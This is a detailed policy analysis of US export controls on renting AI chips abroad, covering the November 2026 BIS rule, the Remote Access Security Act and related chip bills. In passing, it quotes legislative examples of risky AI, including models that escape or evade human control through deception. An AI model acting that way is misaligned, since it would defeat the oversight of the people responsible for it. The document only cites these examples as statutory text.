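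A smaller part of the rule concerns chip factories. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a designer it has not approved is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent company is based in a place where AI chips can't be exported without a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order its own AI chips from a foreign factory through a front company in, say, Singapore. BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

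### A rule that BIS says it did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. Agencies do not normally disclaim their own regulations. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

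Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing a remote access rule, citing two people familiar with the process. But Treasury Secretary Bessent and others were attacking the department over Megaspeed. On the day of the announcement, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. He suggested, ABC News reported, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

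The unusual authorship probably does not make the rule invalid. ECRA gives the powers to the Secretary of Commerce, and an agency may adopt a text that someone else drafted if the authorised official issues it. The authorship could make the rule somewhat harder to defend, because judges give weight to an agency's view partly because of its experience, and BIS has said publicly that others supplied the view. The greater problem is practical, because BIS has to interpret the threshold, decide every application and investigate violations under a rule from which it has publicly distanced itself. Case-by-case review gives both an unenthusiastic agency and a president who wants good relations with Beijing plenty of room to be lenient.

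BIS put the rule into force as an interim final rule, without first publishing a proposal. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a think tank, which says agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies. BIS did not have to show an emergency, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to invite comments first. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Enforcement abroad

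To enforce section 744.24, BIS has to know which company is using which chips in another country. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not who its customers are. Operators know how many chips they have rented out, but they may not know who is behind a reseller. It can be hard to establish even who controls an operator. After two years of investigation by American and Singaporean officials, outsiders still cannot say for certain who controls Megaspeed.

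American officials also cannot inspect a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's cooperation. In the rule, BIS tries to secure that cooperation by threatening governments as well as companies. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and that the United States may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for the country in the export-control system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

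Malaysia has the most at stake among the five. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) cites a report that shares in MN Holdings, a local contractor, fell by as much as 19 per cent during trading on 17 November. The fall is better evidence of investors' first reaction than of the rule's eventual cost, since nobody yet knew how freely BIS would grant licences.

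The Malaysian government's response has been mostly cooperative. A few days before the rule came out, it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported. Such a law would help BIS more than any threat, because Malaysian inspectors can enter buildings that American inspectors cannot. On 18 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply with the new restrictions. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affect data centres that provide services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Section 744.24 is entirely about services to third parties, so operators were told to comply before they knew what compliance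 involved. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements.

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November. Within a day, Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise data-centre operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services, as Tan Ai Leng reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). An Entity List entry does not by itself require this, because it restricts the supply of items and does not forbid a foreign landlord from renting them space. Malaysia's quick response suggests that BIS may get faster results abroad by naming companies than by relying on operators to assess their own customers.

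Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set limits on this cooperation. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies' investments but not similar conditions on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the American condition requires chips produced in Malaysia by American companies to go only to the United States. The November rule instead concerns chips that enter or change use in Malaysia, so he may have been referring to a separate trade negotiation. Applying his distinction to data centres would still create a problem, because Section 744.24 binds Malaysian and Singaporean operators as much as American ones, and the Chinese customers are the reason for the control.

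John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Alibaba, one of the Chinese companies affected, has promised a legal fight over the inclusion of its subsidiary Apex on the Entity List. A successful challenge to that listing would not settle whether BIS can treat a new cloud customer as an in-country transfer. Operators with existing Chinese customers have little time to wait for an answer, because comments on the rule close only 29 days before their licences are due. They will probably have to apply, drop the customers or risk serving them without a licence before BIS makes any changes.

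## What would the Remote Access Security Act change?

The November 2026 rule regulates the rental of computing power only through the chips used to provide it. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let BIS regulate the rental itself, by adding remote access to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers that ECRA already covers. Two very different versions are before Congress, but neither would require a licence as soon as it became law. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to find that a use of controlled technology was risky enough, and BIS would then have to write a control.

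### Three bills with one name

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152, on 9 September 2024. The bill covered a foreign person's use, over a network, of any item on the Commerce Control List if that use "may pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Its examples included training AI models that could escape human control, automate hacking or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Another example, "accessing hacking tools", was too broad, because security companies routinely use such tools to test their customers' defences. The Senate never passed the bill, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

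Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a successor, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The original version dropped the earlier bill's examples, risk test and limit to the Commerce Control List, and let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. Read literally, it would have let BIS require a license for a Canadian's email account on an American server. Two days after the bill was introduced, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 51 votes to 0. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, with a new risk test and no catch-all for other forms of access.

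The House considered the bill under a fast procedure that limits debate but requires a two-thirds majority. Open States, a database of legislation, lists forty minutes of debate. According to the Congressional Record, nobody spoke against the bill. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued for it by saying, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, blamed President Trump for abandoning the Diffusion Rule's limits on remote access without replacing them.

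Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill applied to users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and gave spyware and offensive hacking as examples of the uses it covered. Those limits and examples are in the Senate's bill, not the one the House passed, and his remarks closely follow the announcement by the Office of Senator Dave McCormick. Some members may therefore have thought they were voting for a much narrower power, but a court would still apply the text they passed.

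McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced S. 3519 on 17 December 2025 with Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, giving the bill two sponsors from each party. In June 2026 both the House bill and the Senate bill were still with the Senate Banking Committee. Each will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it or adds its text to a larger measure, such as the annual defence bill.

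### What counts as remote access?

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | A "foreign person of concern", from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Which items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
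| Which services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |
| What the Secretary must find | The use "could pose a serious risk" | The use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Examples of risky uses | None | Certain AI training, offensive hacking, abusive surveillance |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

Under the Senate text, a foreign person of concern can be one of the four governments, or a company that is located or headquartered in one of those countries or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba would qualify because of its parent, and an American carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary because of its location. The definition also includes any person "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of those governments. That covers someone living in Beijing, and it might also cover a Chinese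 citizen living in Toronto, since countries claim some jurisdiction over their citizens abroad. The bill does not settle the point.

The Senate's limits on users and services narrow the power more than the limit to items on the Commerce Control List does, because the list is broad. It includes H100s, but also ordinary laptops that exporters can send to most countries without a licence.

The two risk tests differ more than the rest of the definition. The House version requires the Secretary to conclude only that a use "could" be dangerous, which is easy to say of training a large AI model. The Senate version requires a risk that the use "has demonstrated". Its examples are also in the present tense: an AI model that "substantially lowers the barrier" to making weapons of mass destruction, one that conducts offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically,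 or one that evades human control through deception. H.R. 8152 required only that the model "could" do these things. A cautious Secretary might conclude that someone must train a dangerous model before BIS can restrict the chips.

The bill's reach depends largely on what "the use of the item" means. BIS would probably take it to mean a type of chip and a type of work, so that evidence from one dangerous model could justify a control on all similar training. A provider would argue that the Secretary needs evidence about its own customer. The list of examples is open because it follows the words "such as", but a court would probably expect any unlisted use to resemble the listed ones. Training an ordinary commercial chatbot does not resemble them, and training a model to plan an army's supply routes clearly does not either, although BIS gave military uses as a main reason for the November rule.

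The House text has its own fault requirement, covering only access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This may protect careful companies, because BIS can currently impose a civil penalty for an illegal shipment even if the exporter was not at fault, whereas under the House text access without negligence would not count as remote access. However, the words describe the foreign user's access, while the provider is usually the one who can check whether that access is lawful. For criminal cases, the House kept ECRA's existing standard of wilful wrongdoing.

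### Licences, enforcement and penalties

Both bills consist mostly of small insertions that add remote access, or the provision of it, wherever ECRA gives the government a power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then forbid unauthorised access, require licences, attach conditions to them, and revoke them. It could also notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular customer, without publishing a rule.

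Being on the Entity List does not by itself stop a company from renting chips, and iFlytek rented them while listed. RASA would let BIS restrict listed companies' remote access too. A single amendment to BIS's regulations could then affect hundreds of companies, though the restrictions would have to meet whichever risk test Congress chose.

ECRA already applies regardless of a deal's commercial form, and both bills would extend that principle to remote access. A control would still apply if a provider called a rental a joint research project, or if a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary shared a cluster with engineers in Beijing for free.

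RASA would extend the penalties BIS uses for goods to remote access. The maximum civil fine for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Renting 1,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $4.3 million, so the fine could reach $8.6 million. A wilful violation can mean up to 20 years in prison. BIS can already bar a violator from exporting, and RASA would let it also bar a company from providing remote access to controlled items. That might be the worst civil penalty for a cloud company, because one that rents out Nvidia chips would have to close. ECRA's ban on false statements to the government would also cover remote access, so a customer or reseller that lied about its ownership to help get a licence would be breaking the law.

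Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS could pursue both American and foreign companies for breaking any restrictions it imposed. But BIS would find it harder to collect a fine than to issue one if the company were in Johor and had no American assets.

### Is the Senate's definition of cloud computing too narrow?

Both bills would cover the rental of bare computing power. The Senate version covers no other cloud service, because it borrows its definition from a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American standards agency. NIST divides cloud services according to how much the customer controls:

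- With **infrastructure as a service (IaaS)**, as in the Malaysian rental, the customer controls all the software, including the operating system.
- With **platform as a service (PaaS)**, the customer runs its own programs with tools that the provider supports, while the provider manages the machines and operating systems.
- With **software as a service (SaaS)**, the customer uses the provider's finished program, such as web-based email or a chatbot.

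An AI developer can train a model on rented servers or on a managed training platform. On a managed platform, the developer uploads its code and data and chooses the number of chips, and the provider's software sets up the machines, restarts any that fail and returns the finished model. The chips and the model can be the same in both cases. IAPS objects that the Senate bill would let BIS control a Chinese developer's training run on rented servers but not the same run on a managed platform.

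The criticism is right, and the gap may be even easier to exploit than it implies. A provider could take over management of the operating system, call the product a platform, and keep serving the same customers without moving any chips. BIS could reply that the product was still infrastructure in substance, but it would be arguing over a definition that NIST wrote in 2011 for other purposes.

IAPS distinguishes between which items and which services the power should cover. For items, Congress could limit it to the control-list entries for AI chips, extend it to the whole Commerce Control List, or extend it to everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods without their own entry on the list. For services, it could cover only IaaS, add PaaS, or add SaaS as well. The Senate chose the Commerce Control List and IaaS alone, while the House chose everything subject to the EAR and all three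 types of service. IAPS recommends keeping the Commerce Control List and adding at least a limited version of PaaS. Its suggested wording names managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

The word "operate" could be too broad. It might cover someone who sends questions to a model on the provider's servers, which is closer to using SaaS. A narrower phrase, such as operating a model that the customer supplies, would close the training gap without raising the question of whether ordinary chatbot use is covered.

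Including SaaS is a larger decision, because it would give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS thinks the House text would already give BIS this authority. It cites a letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that two of its models needed licences for release to foreigners. The department relied on its military intelligence controls, and it is unclear whether those cover people who only use a model online. IAPS urges Congress to limit any power over SaaS carefully, but argues that an explicit power might be better than applying rules written for another purpose.

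### One rental under the bill

Take again the Singaporean company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a developer in Beijing. On the day either bill became law, nothing about their contract would change. Regulation would take several steps:

1. The Secretary would determine that Chinese developers' use of such chips to train AI models met the bill's risk test.
2. BIS would inform Congress of the regulation it planned, although it would not need Congress's approval.
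3. BIS would publish the regulation, perhaps with a minimum size and exemptions.
4. The Singaporean company would apply for a licence, and BIS would grant it, refuse it or grant it with conditions.

The rental meets every part of the House definition. It also fits the Senate's, because H100s are on the Commerce Control List, the service is IaaS, and the user is a Chinese company outside the United States and away from the chips. Only the Secretary's finding is uncertain.

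BIS has already shown what conditions it might set. Under its January 2026 policy for sending chips such as the H200 to China, published in the Federal Register, an exporter must list remote users located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Belarus, and those with parent companies there. For the rental in Malaysia, BIS could require the same list and the policy's customer screening. It could also limit the number of chips, forbid the developer to sublet them, or require a report before any training run above a certain size. If the developer broke the terms, BIS could revoke the licence, and the provider would have to cut off access mid-contract.

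Both bills would add remote access to the things the president "shall control" under ECRA. That wording is mandatory, but under both bills' definitions, access does not count as remote access until the Secretary has made a finding, and neither bill sets a deadline for one. A Secretary who preferred to leave Chinese rentals alone could simply not make the finding. Some descriptions of the bill leave out the steps required before any control applies. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) states that the bill "would prohibit" foreign entities from gaining remote access to controlled items without a licence, and Amo told the House that it "demands that the administration act".

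### Objections to the bill

**The power in the House bill is very broad.** It would cover a German engineer who uses American software on a remote server to design circuits, or a Brazilian hospital that uses an American program to read scans. IAPS warns that an overly broad bill would give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". Supporters can point to the Secretary's finding as a safeguard, and to ECRA's policy of using controls only to the extent necessary and after considering the economic effects. BIS already has jurisdiction over almost everything that leaves the United States, and does not require a licence for most of it.

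That reply is partly persuasive, but it depends on BIS showing restraint. Losing a shipment is also less disruptive than losing access to a service that a company uses every hour. Limiting the power in the House bill to items on the Commerce Control List and users from named countries would do little to weaken the bill, because it would still cover the rentals that prompted it.

**American cloud companies would bear new costs.** Wise (2026), a trade lawyer, expects the bill could "significantly disrupt" compliance systems the companies built on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. They would need to know who owned their customers, including those who came through resellers. The Senate sponsors seem to take this seriously, as their bill requires the Secretary to brief Congress on how new controls might affect American cloud companies' competitiveness, and to publish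 a report within a year on privacy, compliance costs and faster licensing.

The November rule has weakened this objection for large data centres abroad, whose operators already have to investigate their customers. The objection remains serious for smaller services, and for data centres inside the United States, which both bills would also cover. BIS could reduce the burden by setting a threshold like the November rule's, but neither bill requires one.

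**Customers might move to foreign providers.** Cloud companies made this argument in 2021 against identity checks that would have bound only American providers. It applies less to RASA because jurisdiction would depend on the item rather than the provider's nationality. A Chinese developer that left Amazon for a Singaporean company would still need permission if that company also used Nvidia chips. The developer could avoid the law by renting chips outside US jurisdiction, though these would probably be slower. It could also break the law and avoid detection by choosing a provider that does little to check its customers.

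Losing customers from friendly countries may be a bigger problem. Under the House text, a future Secretary could restrict a French or Indian company's use of American clouds, so a bank choosing a cloud provider for the next ten years might prefer one that the US government can't restrict. The Senate text doesn't create this risk for companies with no connection to the four named countries.

**Congress would leave the main decisions to the Secretary.** The Secretary would decide which uses are risky, how large a rental must be to be covered and which licences to grant, and ECRA exempts those decisions from most of the usual judicial review. Huizenga sees this as a merit of the bill because it gives "all administrations" flexibility. Congress can hardly write a chip threshold that will still make sense in five years, but it could require the Secretary to publish the reasons for each finding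 and review each finding regularly. Neither bill does this. The Senate bill's ten-year expiry is a cruder check, but it would force Congress to look at the results.

### What would it add to the November rule?

As late as June 2026, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, repeated McCormick's claim that BIS had no power to license rentals. BIS has since required licences for large rentals under existing law, and in its rule it calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". Supporters can still make the more modest argument that BIS can regulate some rentals, but only indirectly and on disputed legal ground.

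This table shows the difference as the details of the Malaysian rental change. In every case, the developer is the only customer in the building from a country under a US arms embargo.

| Customer in Malaysia | Does the November rule require a licence because of the customer? | Could BIS require one under the House text? | Under the Senate text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Beijing developer starts renting 1,000 H100s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
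| It rents 700 instead | No | Yes | Yes |
| It was already renting 1,000 before the rule | In effect, because the operator otherwise risks future restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| It trains on a managed platform with 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Belarusian developer rents 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A French developer with a French parent rents 1,000 | No | Yes | No |

*The last two columns assume that the Secretary has made the necessary finding.*

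BIS could cover the 700-chip rental without new legislation by lowering its threshold, but it would still have to defend treating a change of customer as a transfer of the chips. It would not need that argument if it had the power to regulate access, because it could then require a licence for the user's connection to the chip, whatever had happened to the chip before.

Legislation would also put BIS in a stronger position in court. Even in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, as the words "if the Secretary determines" plainly do. A provider could no longer argue that BIS had turned a law about moving goods into one about services, though it could still argue that the Secretary's finding was unreasonable or that its service fell outside the definition.

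The Senate version could, however, weaken BIS's legal position somewhat. Judges often prefer a specific provision to a general one, so the operator of a managed training platform could argue that Congress had considered remote access and chosen to cover only IaaS. On that view, BIS could not use its older power over in-country transfers to regulate the platform, as the November rule now does. The ten-year expiry raises a similar problem, because it would end the authority "to impose controls on remote access to items", and a provider might claim that the November rule ended with it. BIS would answer that its rule controls transfers of chips, which is probably right, but neither bill includes the one sentence needed to preserve its existing powers.

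The November rule changed the regulations but not the statute, although John Moolenaar, an original cosponsor of H.R. 2683, said it "strengthens our national security laws", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. A later Secretary could therefore repeal the rule or stop enforcing it, as happened to the Diffusion Rule. RASA would make the power to control remote access harder to remove, but it would not require anyone to use that power.

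## What other measures are before Congress?

Three other chip bills are closer than RASA to becoming law. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. A fourth, the Cloud Security Act, deals with rentals more directly, but the House has only sent it to a committee.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a Beijing developer renting chips in Malaysia |
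|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud providers report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department | Little, unless the provider is American |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months | Uncertain, because it includes language on remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported chips are | None, as long as the chips stay in Malaysia |
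| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | None directly |

### Letting cloud providers report their customers

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar announced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). The sponsors say companies currently risk breaking the law if they disclose a customer's content or records to the government.

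That risk comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. It applies to companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network, so it covers chip rental as well as email. The official record of the *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) refers to the two subsections of the 1986 law that list exceptions to its ban on disclosure. One covers the contents of customers' files and messages, and the other covers records such as names and payment details.

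Under the 1986 law, a provider may generally share customer records with another company, but it needs a specific exception or a legal demand before it can give them to a government agency. An American cloud company that suspects a new customer is a front for a blacklisted Chinese firm could therefore warn Nvidia more easily than it could warn BIS. Investigators can subpoena records, but first they have to know which customer to ask about. The bill would let the provider share records with the government before investigators ask.

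The law is less of an obstacle than the sponsors suggest. It already allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or with the customer's consent, which a provider could write into its contracts. A provider might still hesitate to rely on consent given in its standard terms if a customer could sue, and an explicit exception would remove most of that worry.

Providers may be reluctant to use the exception because they would be reporting paying customers whose work they generally say they do not monitor. A report could also create a problem for the provider, which could hardly claim ignorance after telling BIS it thought a customer was designing missiles. It would then have to stop the service or apply for a licence.

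BIS might also be unable to do much with a report. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia to train an ordinary chatbot, no licence requirement covers the rental, even if the provider finds it suspicious. Reports about American-owned data centres abroad would be more useful, because the November 2026 rule applies there. The Singaporean company in Malaysia would gain little from the bill, because its main legal worries about sharing customer data probably come from Singaporean or Malaysian law.

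Moolenaar described a stricter bill, saying in the announcement that it would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also called it a know-your-customer mandate. Both descriptions fit Gottheimer's January draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), better than the bill he introduced on 30 June, whose official title mentions only exceptions for notifying the government.

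The January draft would have put part of BIS's abandoned 2024 proposal into statute. American IaaS providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and pass the results to intelligence agencies if a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity". That term comes from the tax code, where Congress uses it to deny clean-energy tax credits to companies with ties to China and three other countries. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write regulations.

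Even that draft would not have stopped Chinese companies from training models in the United States. Its title mentions AI training, but it would have let the Secretary of Commerce bar a customer only after finding that the customer had used the service for malicious cyber activity. The sponsors gave up mandatory identity checks, but the draft never contained a general power to refuse Chinese AI developers.

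### Banning sales of the best chips

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is the main Senate backer of the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the bill would bar American chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also includes language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. Dave McCormick, who introduced RASA in the Senate, supports that language.

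The ban would change little at first, because BIS has not allowed Blackwell sales to China. But BIS can relax its policy quickly, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. A statute would stop a president from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade deal. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping while the two met in September.

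Congress's power over other licences may be weaker than it sounds. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in January, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described it as giving Congress ultimate control. But since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a law to overturn an executive decision of this kind, and the president can veto that law. A president determined to sell H200s could therefore go ahead unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override a veto. The 30 days would still give opponents warning and force the administration to defend its decision in public.

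According to FDD Action, the Commerce Department would also have to certify that licences for adversaries would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. A cluster in Johor that serves ByteDance uses chips that American companies might have bought, just as a shipment to Shanghai does. If the certification requirement covers only licences for adversaries, it would not apply to the Johor cluster when the buyer was a Malaysian or Singaporean company.

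The bill's language on remote access matters most for rentals. The version Banks announced in July as part of the Senate's defence bill required the Commerce Department to certify that exports of less advanced chips would not facilitate unauthorised remote access (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). This certification is a condition on a shipment, like BIS's terms for H200s, and would not give BIS power over the rental itself or over chips already in Malaysia.

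The certificate also depends on what "unauthorised" means. No general US rule requires foreigners to get permission before using a chip over a network. Under the November 2026 rule, whoever ships the chip or changes its use needs the licence, not the person who logs in. Unless the final text defines "unauthorised", an official could sign the certificate on the grounds that ordinary rentals need no authorisation. RASA would fill this gap by letting BIS decide which remote access needs a licence.

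Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may be another weak point. If the statutory ban covers only sales to particular countries, selling a Blackwell server to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore would still fall under BIS's 2023 rule, which covers companies whose parents are headquartered in China. BIS presumes it should refuse such sales, but it could change that policy without asking Congress. Adding the same headquarters test to the statute would solve the problem.

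### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act addresses chip smuggling. The version Bill Huizenga offered in August 2025 gave the Secretary of Commerce one year to require that chips have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported, reexported or transferred (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). His June 2026 version begins more cautiously, with a study of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). By December, according to Faisal, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

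One way to verify location is to time a signal, as BIS suggested in the Diffusion Rule. Suppose a chip in Johor answers a trusted server in Singapore within a thousandth of a second. Light covers about 300 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back:

$$\frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.001 \text{ s}}{2} = 150 \text{ km}$$

The chip is therefore within 150 kilometres of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can also cause delays.

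This would have helped in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia's first audit could not find about 50,000 chips. But a boxed chip has no power and cannot respond, so the test would have shown only that any chips in warehouses were not running, not whether they were in Malaysia or on their way to China. Locating those chips would still have required inventory checks.

Neither method shows who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia gives the same correct location whether its customer is a Korean film studio or an AI developer in Beijing. Under Huizenga's June text, the study would also cover ways to verify whether someone had "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip. But the word "illegally" excludes lawful access, much as "unauthorised" limits the certificate in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

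Although no statute requires it to, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Such audits would help BIS enforce the November rule only if they also matched groups of chips to the customers using them.

People who work in data centres may be a better source of that information. An engineer in Johor, for example, often knows which customer has reserved a cluster, even if BIS does not. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed by unanimous consent, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. It would reward only reports of violations, so it would help with large rentals that need a licence but not with those below BIS's threshold.

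### Restricting the machines that make chips

The MATCH Act addresses China's domestic chip production. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with those of the United States. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco presents the bill as a way to stop China from getting around American controls through foreign suppliers.

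Negotiators softened the rules on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face a complete ban. This matters commercially to ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. The provision also shows that Congress can write explicit controls on services, which include renting out a chip in Malaysia as well as maintaining a machine in Shanghai.

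The MATCH Act does not cover rentals and could make them more attractive. If the Act slows the growth of China's chip industry, that industry's customers will have more reason to rent Nvidia's chips abroad. The case for tighter equipment controls therefore depends partly on how strictly BIS applies the November rule.

### Where the defence bill stands

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so legislators like to attach other measures to it. In July 2026 the Senate's negotiators planned to include all three chip bills in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes, according to a press report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own versions with bipartisan support. The committee's chair, Brian Mast, had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House.

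By mid-October, the full House had passed one defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The chip measures still needed the consent of Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. On 3 December he signalled support for them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also backs all three chip measures.

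The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, did not yet have a bill number, so neither chamber had voted on it. Export controls would fit most naturally in the last of its nine divisions, "Other Matters". The agreement of 3 December makes it likely, but not certain, that the final bill includes the three chip measures.

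The three did not include RASA or the Cloud Security Act. The reported agreement addresses cloud computing only in the remote-access language that McCormick supports. He may have settled for a narrower provision in a bill that is likely to pass, but he and RASA's House sponsors could try again in the new Congress in January.

A chip measure can still fail late in the process. In November 2025 the White House moved to block the GAIN AI Act, another of Banks's bills, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to countries such as China. Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025) reported that Amazon and Microsoft liked the revised bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it and negotiators left it out. At the hearing on 3 December, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill and asked why he now supported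 it.

The White House's position in 2026 is less clear. Banks presents the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to write Trump's own restrictions into law, which makes it awkward for the administration to oppose. But the bill would also prevent Trump from changing those restrictions freely. If Congress passes the measures as part of the defence bill, he could stop them only by vetoing the bill that authorises military spending.

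In July, Beijing denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That complaint fits the MATCH Act best, because the act would interrupt existing trade between Chinese factories and Dutch and Japanese suppliers. It fits the Blackwell ban less well, because American companies are already barred from selling those chips to China.

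## Can export controls reach computing done inside the United States?

The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, but export law barely applies to it because of how ECRA defines two terms. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, an export sends an item "out of the United States", and an in-country transfer changes an item's use or user "within the same foreign country". BIS can therefore require a license for a chip in Virginia only when someone wants to take it abroad. Until then, it makes little difference under ECRA whether a Chinese company is renting the chip or an American one is using it to train the world's most powerful model.

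### A Beijing developer rents chips in Virginia

Suppose the developer in Beijing rents its 1,000 H100s from an American cloud company in Virginia instead of a Singaporean one in Malaysia. The chips came from Taiwan, so shipping them to Virginia was an import, not a reexport. If a Korean film studio was using the chips last month, their end use may well have changed, but any change happened in the United States, not in a foreign country. BIS's best argument for licensing a change of customer in Malaysia therefore does not apply in Virginia.

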